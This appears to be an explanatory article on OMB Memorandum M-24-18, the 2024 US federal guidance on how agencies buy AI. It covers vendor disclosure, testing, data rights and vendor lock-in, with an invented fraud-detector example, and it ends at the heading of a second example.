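# OMB Memorandum M-24-18: the 2024 US federal rules for buying AI, and their replacement

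## Why OMB wrote rules for buying AI

Memorandum M-24-18 gave US federal agencies instructions for buying artificial intelligence (AI). It came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how federal agencies spend and manage. Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, signed it on 24 September 2024, and the White House (2024) released it on 3 October. In the memo, titled *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Young (2024) told agencies what to ask of vendors, how to test what they bought, which rights in data and models to keep, and how to avoid depending on a single supplier. The memo stayed in force for about six months, until OMB replaced it with M-25-22, one of two AI memos it issued under the next administration on 3 April 2025 (The Government Contractor, 2025).

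The federal government buys so much that its purchasing rules matter well outside Washington. The White House put federal purchasing at more than $750 billion a year. In 2023, the government spent over $100 billion on information technology alone.

### From need to closeout

In the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the general rulebook for federal contracts, "acquisition" means the whole process of buying by contract, and M-24-18 used the word in the same sense. The process begins when an agency establishes that it needs something. For example, an agency that reviews applications for veterans' benefits might want software to summarise them. Its staff describe what the software has to do and study what the market offers. They then publish a solicitation, a document in which the agency states its requirements and asks vendors for offers. Vendors send proposals, and the agency compares them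 and awards a contract. Once the winner starts work, contract staff monitor performance, accept or reject what the vendor delivers, and pay for what they accept. At closeout the two sides settle what remains, and the agency keeps whatever the contract entitles it to. A vendor only has to provide what the contract states, so anything the agency left out at the start is hard to get later.

AI fits this sequence badly. An agency accepts goods by acknowledging that they conform to the contract, and for office chairs that is nearly the last step. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties nonprofit, warned OMB that ordinary acceptance rules may not be enough for AI, because a model that works on delivery can become less suited to its task over time. Vendors also add AI features to products that agencies already have under contract. Young wanted contractors to give notice before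 doing so, and told agencies to budget from the start for monitoring and repairs.

The other strain is that each party may lack knowledge about the system or its use. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy nonprofit, pointed out that an agency may not know how the developer trained a system it deploys or where the system tends to fail. The developer may never have expected anyone to run the product on highly sensitive records. Many vendors also build their products on another company's model and may know little about that model.

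Test results from elsewhere do not close the gap. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the government, cautioned in *AI's Procurement Challenge* (2023) that AI that performs well in one setting may not do so in another. The summarising software above is an example from OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a reply to public comments on an earlier memo. Commenters had asked OMB to fold its AI checks into FedRAMP, the government's central security approval for cloud services. OMB refused, saying that a tool for summarising news articles needs quite different testing when an agency uses it on veterans' applications.

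The contract has to contain every right to test and inspect that the agency will need, but the agency writes it when it knows least about the product. NAIAC suggested contract language that would have the agency and vendor work out the evaluation together once the project was running, instead of locking in the vendor's proposed methods at the bidding stage.

### A statute, an order and a deadline

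The instruction to write purchasing rules came from Congress. Section 7224(d) of the Advancing American AI Act, passed in 2022, directed OMB to develop "an initial means" of aligning AI contracts with its guidance on how agencies use AI. The Federal Register (2024) notice in which OMB later sought public comment restates the aims that the statute set. The rules had to:

- address privacy, civil rights and civil liberties;
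- address who owns and secures the data that a contractor creates or handles for the government;
- include considerations for securing training data, algorithms and other components against misuse, unauthorised alteration, degradation or being made inoperable;
- address anything else the OMB director thought relevant to the proper use and protection of privacy and government data.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a clock. OMB had 180 days, counted from the day it issued its memo on agencies' use of AI, to produce the purchasing rules. That memo, M-24-10, appeared on 28 March 2024. The 180th day was 24 September, the date on M-24-18. (OMB's reply to comments counts the 180 days from the signing of the executive order, which would have put the deadline in April; only the count from M-24-10 gives September.)

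Most of the requirements that contracts then had to include came from M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), which singled out "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. AI was rights-impacting when its output served as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity that had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; equal opportunities, for instance in housing or employment; or access to critical government services. AI was safety-impacting when its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets. Software that screened job applicants or looked for benefits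 fraud was presumed to be rights-impacting, and software that ran the safety-critical functions of a dam or moved a vehicle was presumed to be safety-impacting. An agency's chief AI officer could waive either presumption with adequate justification.

For both kinds, agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt minimum practices, including an impact assessment, testing in real-world conditions and ongoing monitoring. If they did not, they had to stop using the system unless they had an extension or waiver. But an agency cannot test a purchased system in real-world conditions if the vendor will not allow it, or assess a model if the vendor will disclose nothing about it. M-24-10 offered only recommendations on procurement. OMB explained that it required no particular contract language there and would address procurement in a separate action, which became M-24-18.

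The statute also outlasted the executive order. The replacement, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), is based on the same section 7224(d)(1).

### Whom the memo bound

M-24-18 bound only agencies. Young stated in a footnote that it created no rights or obligations for contractors or the public. The memo therefore did not itself oblige a vendor to hand over test results, though a contract could. A person harmed by a badly tested system also could not rely on the memo for a claim against the agency.

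OMB had firmer power over the agencies themselves. When a commenter on the draft of M-24-10 doubted that OMB could order agencies to stop using non-compliant AI, OMB cited two AI statutes and its long-standing authority to set binding government-wide policy on information technology. Other commenters wanted OMB to make budget approvals depend on compliance. OMB declined to commit to that in advance, and M-24-18 named no penalty for noncompliance either.

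The memo used "must" and "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Many of the requirements were qualified. For example, agencies had to include a contract term on reporting serious AI incidents, generally within 72 hours, but only "to the greatest extent practicable", so an agency that had made a real effort and failed could still buy. Other provisions said only that agencies "must consider" whether they needed certain information from a vendor. The wording was not entirely consistent, as the schedule of requirements at the end of the memo includes a provision on biometric systems that uses "should".

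### What OMB asked, and what it heard

OMB sought outside views before writing the rules. It published a request for information in the Federal Register on 29 March 2024, the day after it issued M-24-10. OMB asked ten questions under two headings, "Strengthening the AI Marketplace" and "Managing the Performance and Risks of AI", and requested responses of no more than eight pages by 29 April. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the business lobby, complained that 30 days allowed only limited feedback. The Center for Democracy & Technology sent fourteen pages. Other civil society groups filed jointly in EPIC and the Brennan Center for Justice's *Comments Regarding the Office of Management and Budget's Request for Information* (2024).

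The sharpest disagreement was over how much an agency should be able to see inside a product. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told OMB that the government should not request training data at all. It argued that procurement officials could not get through the data, that reading it would not explain a model's outputs, and that both the data and the model's weights (the numerical values a model learns in training) are trade secrets. It wanted agencies to rely on vendors' disclosure documents, with more detail for riskier uses. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted much more disclosure, though mostly about tests and less about training. It asked for results broken down by race, gender and disability. It also asked for the input, output and score of every test item, because an average can hide the few errors that matter most to an agency, and for an interface where officials could try their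 own examples before signing a contract. The two positions are partly compatible, since a vendor could publish every test item and still keep its training data private.

The Chamber and the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, both said vendors should test performance against technical criteria and agencies should test suitability for the task. The Center for Democracy & Technology expected agencies to do much of the work after initial testing, and proposed a separate contract for independent auditors to check vendors' claims. The Future of Privacy Forum was wary of any fixed split, since "developer" and "deployer" often don't describe the parties accurately. It wanted each contract to specify each party's duties, in proportion to risk. It also asked for a "fitness test" to show that a product meets the Privacy Act, the 1974 law on federal records about individuals.

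They also wanted different tools. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to OMB on Responsible AI Procurement* called for a menu of voluntary standard clauses, modelled on European ones that grew out of the city of Amsterdam's contracts. The think tank did not want the European clauses copied in full, because one draft clause requires suppliers to provide error-free data, which it considered often infeasible and unnecessary. The Chamber preferred existing standards and commercial buying procedures, and thought it was too early to standardise any particular way of assessing models. The Center for Democracy & Technology asked for amendments to the FAR.

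### From questions to provisions

The similarity between several provisions of M-24-18 and commenters' requests is weak evidence that the comments influenced the memo. A month before the comment deadline, Young had already recommended in M-24-10 that agencies secure rights to their data, stop vendors from training commercial products on it without permission, test AI in the environment where it would run, and guard against vendors that favour their own products.

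Question 2 is the clearest example. In it, OMB asked about egress fees, which cloud companies charge customers for moving their data elsewhere, and about self-preferencing, in which vendors favour their own products. Under section 5 of the memo, contract requirements had to reflect the principle of service without egress fees "where relevant and practicable". Young only strongly encouraged agencies to consider, among other practices, whether vendors avoided self-preferencing when comparing them. None of the four commenters had asked for a limit on egress fees, which OMB had raised itself. The Center for Democracy & Technology had urged agencies to let competition outweigh the lowest price in suitable cases. The memo partly met that request by encouraging agencies to prioritise technical capability rather than default to the cheapest acceptable bid.

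Section 4(d)(ii) addressed access, the subject of question 5. For rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, agencies had to obtain the information they needed to monitor the system and comply with M-24-10, and had to consider eight categories of information. The level of transparency was to match the risk of the use, as the Chamber and the Future of Privacy Forum had asked. The Chamber got only part of what it wanted on training data. The list covers the data's source, quality and selection and does not call for the data sets themselves, but Young elsewhere allowed agencies to request training logs detailed enough to reproduce the training. The list includes performance by demographic group but not the item-by-item test results that the Center for Democracy & Technology had sought.

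OMB had also asked in question 5 whether a standard clause was the best way to secure access, but M-24-18 contains none. Instead, OMB left the Chief AI Officers Council, a body of agencies' AI leads, to consider collecting sample clauses and sharing them among agencies. This deferred a decision on the menu the Center for Data Innovation had requested. OMB also left the FAR unchanged, but promised to work with members of the council that maintains it on whether further policy was needed.

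Section 4(d)(iii) covers question 6, on who tests. OMB did not set a fixed division of testing between vendor and agency. Contracts had to specify the vendor's checks, much as the Future of Privacy Forum had proposed, and agencies had to use data of their own choosing in any independent evaluation. Outside testers could act for an agency, but the memo did not create the separate auditing contract that the Center for Democracy & Technology had envisioned. The memo also left out the Privacy Act "fitness test" and instead required agencies to involve their privacy officials before issuing a solicitation.

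Section 4(c)(iii) covers the subject of question 7, protecting the government's data and the vendor's intellectual property. It required agencies to include contract terms setting out who owned what. It also recommended, but did not require, a permanent ban on using agency data to train commercial AI. The Center for Democracy & Technology had asked for a stricter rule that vendors could use the data only to deliver the contracted service, and for a signed certificate whenever they deleted it. OMB did not ask for certificates, but it recommended that contracts let vendors collect and retain agency information only when reasonably necessary for the contract's purposes.

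## Deciding which purchases were covered and what vendors had to disclose and test

M-24-18 covered AI that an agency bought on its own or as part of a larger product or service. It excluded software that only follows rules written by people, such as a program that flags every benefit claim above a fixed amount. If the program instead used a model that had learned from past claims, the memo applied, however small the model was.

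### Common commercial products and other exclusions

The Advancing American AI Act exempts any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor or map navigation. Young interpreted the exemption as covering only products that were widely available to the public, rather than specialised or customised for the agency, and that had substantial purposes apart from AI, rather than AI as a primary purpose. An ordinary word processor that suggests text and corrects spelling would likely qualify. It would likely lose the exemption if the agency ordered a customised version, or if staff used it mainly for its AI functions.

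The law firm Covington (2024) pointed out that this exemption is narrower than the FAR's definition of a commercial product, which allows minor modifications and modifications customary in the market. A vendor could not assume that a lightly adapted product was exempt from M-24-18 because it counted as commercial under the FAR. The word-processor example also depends partly on how people use the software, so one office could be exempt while another with the same licence was not.

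The memo did not apply to the intelligence community or to AI bought as a component of a national security system. Research was also exempt, unless its purpose was to develop a particular AI application within the agency. An agency did not have to follow the memo when it examined an AI tool because the tool's maker was under investigation, but it did when it used the tool to investigate someone else. Independent regulatory agencies had to comply, even though Executive Order 14110 had left them out of its definition of "agency".

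The hardest exclusion to apply was for "incidental" AI, which a contractor chooses to use though the contract does not require it. In Young's example, an agency hires a vendor to recommend which roads to build first, and the vendor uses an AI model to forecast traffic in each neighbourhood. The agency is buying a report, but the model affects the recommendations. Young wanted officials to ask vendors about such uses, especially where they could affect rights or safety, but did not explain when an optional tool stops being incidental.

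An agency could also receive AI it had not asked for. Officials were to consider requiring bidders to report any AI they planned to use, even if the solicitation did not mention it. Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition* (2024) interpreted the vendor's duty to notify the agency of new AI features as also requiring the agency's acceptance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, later reported in *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) that some agencies had sought AI through new contracts, while in other cases industry had introduced it.

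### Effects on rights or safety, and the deadlines

Agencies next had to determine whether the planned use was rights-impacting or safety-impacting, the two M-24-10 categories that called for extra safeguards. Where practicable, they had to state the answer in the solicitation so that bidders knew what the contract would involve. An agency that could not yet foresee its uses was supposed to decide during planning whether the contract should support rights-impacting or safety-impacting ones. If an agency bought a system for a use in neither category and later used it for decisions about people's rights, it had to update the contract.

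A chief AI officer needed a documented risk assessment of the specific system and its context to remove a listed use, such as fraud detection, from these categories. M-24-10 also required the officer to report the decision to OMB within 30 days.

The category determined the deadline.

| Date | Contracts | What agencies had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2024 | Existing contracts for rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI | Identify them |
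| 1 December 2024 | Those contracts, and new ones for such AI | Make them comply with M-24-10 and the related terms of M-24-18 |
| 23 March 2025 | Other AI contracts from solicitations issued on or after this date, and renewals or extensions exercised after it | Apply M-24-18 |

The deadlines were poorly coordinated. An agency that could not meet M-24-10's minimum practices in time could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year, but only before 15 October 2024, more than two weeks before the deadline for identifying the contracts. An agency that discovered in late October that a contract could not comply in time needed a waiver instead. Its chief AI officer had to find in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Without that finding, the agency had to stop using the system until it complied. For ordinary AI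 contracts, the rules took effect only eleven days before OMB replaced the memo.

### Who had to review the plan

M-24-18 required each agency to write its own procedures for screening planned AI purchases, bringing in the right experts, and passing difficult decisions upwards. It did not name one official who had to approve a purchase. It listed the relevant fields of expertise as acquisition, information technology, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, budgeting, data, law and programme evaluation.

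Under the memo, privacy officials had the firmest role, since agencies had to involve them while still defining what the system should do. The White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024) explained that early involvement would let them identify and manage privacy risks. Chief information officers could block contracts under an older statute, which barred most major agencies other than the Department of Defense from signing any information technology contract without the chief information officer's review and approval. The memo gave civil rights staff no comparable power.

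Chief AI officers had until 23 March 2025 to report their progress to OMB and to submit a plan for coordinating purchases with the heads of procurement, finance, information security and privacy, among others.

### What vendors had to disclose

For rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, section 4(d)(ii) of the memo listed eight categories of information that agencies had to consider demanding:

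- **A.** Performance figures, including real-world performance for demographic and other subgroups.
- **B.** The training data's source, selection, quality and fitness for the purpose, the period it covers, the input features used and any filters applied.
- **C.** Evaluations of the programme that delivers the AI, with their methods, data and results.
- **D.** The same kind of detail about testing and validation data, including how far they overlap with the training data.
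- **E.** How the system uses, transforms and retains the data that users put in, and whether the vendor can see it.
- **F.** The version, capabilities and safeguards of any model inside the product, as far as the vendor has this information.
- **G.** The intended purpose, known limitations, and known or likely unintended consequences.
- **H.** Measures of how well the system protects data in storage and in transit.

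M-24-18 required agencies to do more than consider an item when they needed it to satisfy a law or policy: they had to require it in the solicitation, the contract or both. M-24-10 had already created that need for many systems. It required every impact assessment to document where the data came from and how well it represented the real world. An agency that could not obtain the data after a reasonable effort had to get an adequate description from the vendor. Much of category B was therefore compulsory in practice. Category C was more often optional, because M-24-10 called for a full programme evaluation only in some cases.

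The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments to the Office of Management and Budget's Request* (2024) sought protection for vendors' secrets. So did SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, which asked OMB to prohibit agencies from publishing anything protected by intellectual property law or otherwise sensitive to vendors. EPIC and the Brennan Center for Justice, by contrast, told OMB that few vendors gave agencies enough information for meaningful tests, audits or impact assessments. They wanted vendors to publish their disclosures and withhold only what was strictly necessary to protect legitimate trade secrets.

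M-24-18 said transparency should be "commensurate with the risk and impact of the use case". An assistant that helps staff find the leave policy would call for much less disclosure than a system that helps decide who receives benefits. Agencies also had to consider whether the vendor had developed the system or only deployed it, since a reseller may not have the information.

This answers the complaint about burden well, but it only partly answers the complaint about trade secrets. Most of the listed items are descriptions and results, which a vendor can often provide without handing over its data or weights. M-24-10 also let agencies test a closed system from outside by sending it queries and studying the outputs. But the rule does not settle what happens when a detail is both necessary and secret. Covington advised contractors to mark proprietary documents carefully, but this helps only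 after they have agreed to hand the documents over.

The rule also let each agency decide how much transparency to require, as Covington noted, so two agencies could demand quite different things about the same product. A Senate bill, the PREPARED for AI Act, would have required agencies to set up a risk classification system, but Mintz's *OMB Issues Additional Guidance to Federal Agencies on their Acquisition of AI* (2024) reported that the bill had seen no activity since July and was unlikely to pass. The only firm minimum was whatever M-24-10 required. If a vendor refused to supply that and the agency could not get it another way, the agency could not use the system without an extension or waiver.

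### Testing terms

For their own evaluations, agencies were to use test data that resembled what the system would process in use, and to keep it from the vendor as far as practicable. M-24-10 had explained that a model trained on the test data can learn spurious patterns that make it look accurate in the test but hurt its performance afterwards. Keeping the data secret is difficult when the product runs on the vendor's servers, but an agency could at least use new records for each round of testing.

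Contracts also had to give the agency, or outside testers working for it, enough access and time to run any required tests in real-world conditions. Or the vendor could run the tests and regularly report the results, in enough detail, where feasible, for others to verify or reproduce them. The second option is easier for the agency but relies on the vendor to test its own product.

A contract could not stop an agency from disclosing how it tested a system or what it found. EPIC and the Brennan Center for Justice had complained that contractual limits on disclosure hindered oversight, and this rule removed one such limit. It did not require agencies to publish anything, and it covered only testing, so a contract could still keep the vendor's design documents confidential.

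"Where appropriate", vendors had to supply the results of tests for algorithmic discrimination and describe the groups tested, or provide an equally detailed third-party evaluation. M-24-18 did not define "appropriate", but an agency with a rights-impacting system had little choice but to get such results, from the vendor or elsewhere, because M-24-10 required it to check for significant differences in performance across demographic groups.

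These checks had to continue after the purchase. The contract had to let the agency evaluate performance and risks regularly, for instance every quarter. M-24-10 separately required a human review and a new real-world test at least once a year and after any significant modification.

The memo's requirements for fixing problems were weaker. Agencies had to keep the ability to update their safeguards throughout the contract, but they only had to consider clauses that would make a vendor act, and could reject them and still comply with that part of the memo. One such clause would require the vendor to correct unwanted behaviour, for example by retraining the model. Another would require each new version to meet performance standards before release, or require the vendor to return to the old version if the new one failed.

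### Incidents, notice and appeals

To cover failures between tests, contracts for these systems also had to require vendors to report serious incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred, or in "a timely manner based on the severity of the incident". Each agency decided what counted as serious. Young's examples included direct harm to rights or safety, damaged property, the loss of a mission-critical system and loss of life.

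The law firm Wiley's client alert *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition Will Impact Government Contractors* warned that the deadline for reporting serious incidents might add another timeline to those contractors already follow after cyber and other incidents. Covington added that the memo encouraged agencies to harmonise their criteria but did not require it, and that agencies had not managed this for cybersecurity reports, which had been around much longer. A vendor with five agency customers could therefore face five definitions of a serious incident. The more important limit for the agency is that the vendor still has to notice the incident. EPIC and the Brennan Center for Justice had criticised this reliance on vendors to report their own failures, and the memo kept it but added a deadline.

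M-24-10 required agencies using rights-impacting AI to tell people when it had led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits, and to offer human review where practicable. An agency may need the vendor's help to explain which data a decision relied on, so M-24-18 required contracts to include whatever access, information or documents the agency needed to carry out its notice and appeal plans. It also told agencies to consider setting deadlines for the vendor. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported appeals as long as people made them to the agency and not to the vendor.

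### An invented example: the fraud detector

Suppose an agency bought a custom system in January 2025 to flag benefit claims for fraud investigation. M-24-18's disclosure and testing terms would have applied, because the exclusion for common commercial products did not cover custom systems and M-24-10 presumed fraud detection in government services to be rights-impacting.

The agency collected 1,000 past claims that its investigators had confirmed as honest and that the vendor had never seen. The system flagged 50 of them, just as the vendor's figure predicted. Staff then split the results by demographic group:

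| Group | Honest claims | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 800 | 32 | 4% |
| Smaller group | 200 | 18 | 9% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The vendor's figure was correct, but honest people in the smaller group were more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. If the system treated both groups alike, a gap this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. With only 100 claims, the same rates would have produced about three wrong flags in one group and two in the other, too few to show whether the system treated the groups differently. The agency could make its sample large enough because it controlled the test data.

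The agency found the gap because its contract let it test the system on its own data. It could have learned of the gap earlier by demanding performance figures for each group (category A) or the vendor's bias test results. The contract could not bar the agency from publishing its findings.

Getting the system fixed was less certain. M-24-10 required the agency to mitigate disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, and to stop using the system for decisions if it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. Neither memo set a number above which a gap counted as significant. If the agency's contract had required the vendor to correct the system whenever one group's rate of wrong flags was more than 1.5 times another's, the vendor would have had to retrain or adjust the model, because the ratio here was 2.25. The agency could then have tested the new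 version on fresh claims before it went live. Without that clause, the agency could still have stopped using the system, but it would have had to negotiate for the repair and probably pay for it.

### Biometrics and generative AI

When buying systems that identify people by their faces, fingerprints or other biometric traits, agencies were to seek contract terms for verifying that the systems had not been trained on unlawfully collected data and were accurate across different groups. The memo also recommended terms under which vendors would submit facial recognition systems to government testing where practicable, let agencies adjust how close a match must be, and keep detailed logs.

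An agency that buys a generative AI chatbot for all its staff cannot list the uses in advance. Young called such systems "general use enterprise-wide generative AI". The term covered widely applicable systems bought for purposes too broad to define beforehand, either for users in more than one part of an agency or through a contract that serves several organisations. It included generative AI that came with an operating system or cloud service, but not tools bought for one narrow task. Contracts for general use systems needed extra terms even if no planned use affected rights or safety.

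Vendors had to ensure that realistic synthetic images, audio and video carried a watermark, signed metadata or another technical marker. The marker had to identify the output as AI-generated and name the specific model. Text did not need a marker. Vendors also had to document how they trained and evaluated the system, including the data, the labour behind it, the computing power and the model's design.

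Contracts had to require best practices for preventing toxic, false, violent or illegal output. Vendors had to make their best efforts to remove known child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery from the training data, for instance by checking the data against the database of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. They also had to document which filters the product contained and which ones the agency could adjust. Agencies were asked only to consider terms against misuse by their own staff, such as requiring the product to refuse prompts for prohibited outputs.

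Vendors had to give agencies the results of their tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and explain how they had addressed any problems found. M-24-18 encouraged agencies to ask for results on nine kinds of risk, including information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, false statements, and leaks of private data. Before choosing a product, agencies had to compare those available on performance, cost, safety and security under expected conditions. They could not prefer a proprietary model to an open-source one merely because it was proprietary.

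## Writing contract terms on data, ownership and changing vendors

After choosing a product, an agency had to settle in the contract who would own what. In the hypothetical fraud detector above, the agency supplies past benefit claims and the vendor supplies a model it developed at its own expense. During the contract, the vendor's staff clean and label the claims and use them to adjust the model. The original claims plainly belong to the agency and the original model to the vendor, but it is harder to decide who owns the labelled claims and the adjusted model.

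M-24-18 used the term "derived products" for anything a contractor created while transforming data to train, test or validate a model, and for any model, system or service developed with the data. Agencies had to check that licences and terms of service clearly gave them the rights they needed over their own data and over derived products, though they did not have to own every derived product. They also had to work out an approach to intellectual property that served their mission without locking them in to a vendor or adding unnecessary cost.

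### From a licence to the copyright itself

M-24-18 relied on existing clauses in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) to set the actual rights. An agency gets the fewest rights by buying the vendor's ordinary commercial licence. Under the FAR's *Computer software* section, agencies buy commercial software on the terms the vendor customarily offers the public, as long as these are lawful and meet the agency's needs. The agency gets only the rights in that licence. This is quick and works well for a product that staff use unmodified, but it is a poor fit for the fraud detector because a licence written for the general public is unlikely to cover labelled benefit claims.

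Privately developed software can also come with "restricted rights". The agency may run, back up and modify the software and show it to its support contractors, but generally may not release it further. This lets the agency keep the system working without exposing the vendor's trade secrets more widely.

Unlimited rights go much further, allowing the agency to use, alter and publish material for any purpose and to let others do so, including a rival vendor. A standard clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Rights in Data-General* (2014), gives the government these rights by default in data, including software, first produced under the contract. Section 5(a)(iii) of M-24-18 repeated the clause's list of rights almost word for word. The vendor can normally keep using the material, so it can still sell the work to other customers.

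The agency's strongest option is the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Rights in Data-Special Works* (2007) clause, which lets it order the vendor to assign the copyright and bars the vendor from reusing the material without written permission. The regulation's *Rights in Data and Copyrights* subpart reserves this clause mainly for work made for the government's own use, or work whose distribution the agency needs to limit. One of its examples is mission-sensitive software whose release could harm the agency's work or a later competition. A fraud detector might qualify, since people who studied it could learn how to evade it. But the vendor gives up other sales of the work and will probably want to be paid for that.

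It is unclear where the adjusted model falls in this range. The default grant of unlimited rights does not cover minor modifications to privately developed software. A vendor could argue that retraining its model on the agency's claims was a minor modification, while the agency could argue that it produced a new model. The clause's definitions do not mention model weights, so it is safest for the contract to name the adjusted model and state who may do what with it.

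Data rights are also of little use if the vendor doesn't deliver the data. The FAR's data-rights clauses determine what the government may do with data, but the contract must separately list what the vendor has to hand over. Otherwise, an agency might have unlimited rights in labelled claims that exist only on the vendor's servers. Young therefore recommended setting a process and timetable for delivering data, models, software and documentation, and keeping them available for as long as the agency might need them, for instance to retrain the model.

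*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) review of 13 AI purchases, describes a damage-assessment model at the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Officials there could not share the model's outputs with federal and state partners because they had not obtained certain data rights when they awarded the contract. Officials on Maven, a programme at an intelligence agency outside M-24-18's scope, still wanted more training on data-rights clauses after a two-day meeting on the subject. Some officials with more established systems told GAO that the government should put owning data ahead of acquiring algorithms. That seems right for the fraud detector, because well-labelled claims can also train the next model, whoever builds it.

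### What the vendor could do with the data

Young recommended barring vendors from training commercial AI on agency data or the system's outputs. Vendors needed the agency's consent for other training on the data, such as adjusting the agency's own fraud detector.

If a contract left out the bar, the vendor could take the omission as permission to improve its commercial model with the agency's material. The FAR's standard clause lets a vendor use any data that it first produced or specifically used in performing the contract, unless the law, the contract or a restrictive marking on the data prevents it. The bar also had to be permanent, because otherwise the vendor could use the material this way once the contract ended.

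The recommended limit on retention covered prompts, outputs and model weights as well as the original records. Its standard, "reasonably necessary", is open to argument. For example, a vendor might want to keep old prompts for years in case it has to investigate a fault. A contract could prevent such disputes by setting a retention period for each kind of data.

The contract had to explain how the vendor would comply with the government's data policies, including those on storage, labelling and retention, and who would have what level of access. It also had to cover disclosure of copyrighted material in the training data, but Young did not specify whether vendors had to name every work or could just say that there were some.

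For most AI, M-24-18 recommended but did not require that agencies seek contract terms letting them find out how the vendor had trained the model. Agencies could ask for logs of where the data came from, how the vendor had cleaned it and which settings it had used. These terms were partly for security, because when a vendor trains a model on agency data, someone may plant misleading examples in the data, or the model may later output records from its training data.

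Covington expected these provisions to make intellectual property negotiations more contested. Its advice to mark deliverables has a firm basis in the FAR, which allows the government to claim unlimited rights in data delivered without restrictive markings. The vendor normally has six months to ask to add a missing notice, but the agency may already have passed the data on by then.

| Subject | Required | Recommended or optional |
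|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Terms dividing ownership and rights; a check of licences for rights over agency data and derived products | The choice of particular clauses; a check on where the vendor's data came from |
| Agency data | Terms on how the vendor would follow data policies | The limit on retention; the bar on training |
| Copyright | Terms on disclosing copyrighted training material | Disclosure of synthetic or third-party data |
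| Training records | Nothing for AI in general | Documentation of training; logs; access to the trained model |

Covington and Crowell & Moring, law firms that advise vendors, both described the check on the origins of a vendor's data as a requirement. But Young used the word "should" for this check and left it out of the memo's schedule of requirements.

### Why agencies get stuck with a vendor

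Many of these terms also guard against vendor lock-in, in which changing vendors costs so much that an agency stays with the one it has. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2024) documented the problem in ordinary software. Five of the six agencies GAO selected had run into restrictive licensing. Three had to buy the same licences again to use their software in the cloud, and two paid extra to run a vendor's software on another company's cloud. When a contract ended at one agency, the contractor demanded payment before the agency could regain ownership of its data. Six agencies are too few to show how common such problems are across government. None of these cases concerned AI, but the same clauses could cause the same trouble in an AI contract.

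Section 5(a) of M-24-18 set out six principles that contract requirements had to reflect "where relevant and practicable". Young relied mainly on portability to limit switching costs, with the vendor storing data and models in a form that another vendor can reuse without conversion. At the end of the contract, the vendor might also hand over the documentation and components that the agency needs to keep operating. The agency was to have appropriate rights to code, data and models first produced under the contract. Those rights would let a new vendor start from the labelled claims but would not give the agency the first vendor's underlying model.

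A system that only its current vendor understands is hard to move, even when the files are portable. As a remedy, vendors were to transfer their knowledge by showing agency staff how the AI worked, writing and carrying out a plan to train them, and documenting what another company would need to take over the system or build on it.

Licences can lock an agency in by forbidding uses it later needs, such as running the software on a different cloud. M-24-18 called for transparent terms that did not unduly restrict how an agency could reasonably expect to use the product or its underlying infrastructure. An agency had to think about those uses before signing, because an unexpected use would be hard to defend later.

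Hidden prices make it hard for an agency to judge whether changing vendors is worthwhile. Vendors were to agree to agencies' requests for prices across the whole life of the system, and to offer services without egress fees. The contract could not stop an agency from sharing those prices with other agencies unless the law prohibited sharing, the contract identified the information as classified, or the agency's senior procurement executive found a compelling business reason for secrecy. That official had to consult the Administrator for Federal Procurement Policy first and could not delegate the decision. This may have been the least welcome of the six principles for vendors that charged agencies very different prices for the same product.

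Young also blamed lock-in on maintenance and auditing practices meant to keep agencies from leaving or cutting back. None of the six principles explicitly addressed these practices.

### Keeping other vendors in the running

The rest of the memo's advice on competition was mostly voluntary. Young strongly encouraged agencies to make interoperability, the ability of systems to exchange information and work together, a criterion for comparing bids. Evidence could include well-defined interfaces to other software, or open-source licences for models and data sets.

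Agencies could also buy the parts of an AI system through separate contracts, with one company labelling the data and another integrating the system. They could describe what they needed without naming a vendor or model, so that a project could test a new model and switch to it. A senior official at the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that other agencies buy through, told GAO that today's AI market is like the search engine market of the early 2000s. The official warned agencies against committing to a product that might lose out to competitors, as AltaVista did.

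M-24-18 also suggested that agencies run pilots with several vendors, sign shorter contracts and consider companies other than their current supplier. These steps all take work. An agency that buys the parts of a system separately has to make sure they work together, and officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed said they had trouble getting access to technical experts.

One practice Young encouraged agencies to favour was selling without bulk pricing arrangements, because volume discounts can draw an agency's spending towards one company. This advice is in tension with GSA's schedules of pre-approved vendors, which exist partly to get agencies volume prices. A discount that lasts only as long as the agency stays with the vendor is worth less than it looks, but the memo included no method for calculating the difference.

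The rule against favouring proprietary models in general use systems was firmer. Young cautioned against assuming that proprietary products are safer. An agency that runs an open-source model on its own machines can isolate it from unsecured networks, but must pay for the hardware and energy. Young wrote that running the model in-house might still save money in the long run, and suggested a secure cloud as a compromise.

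### An invented example: replacing the fraud detector

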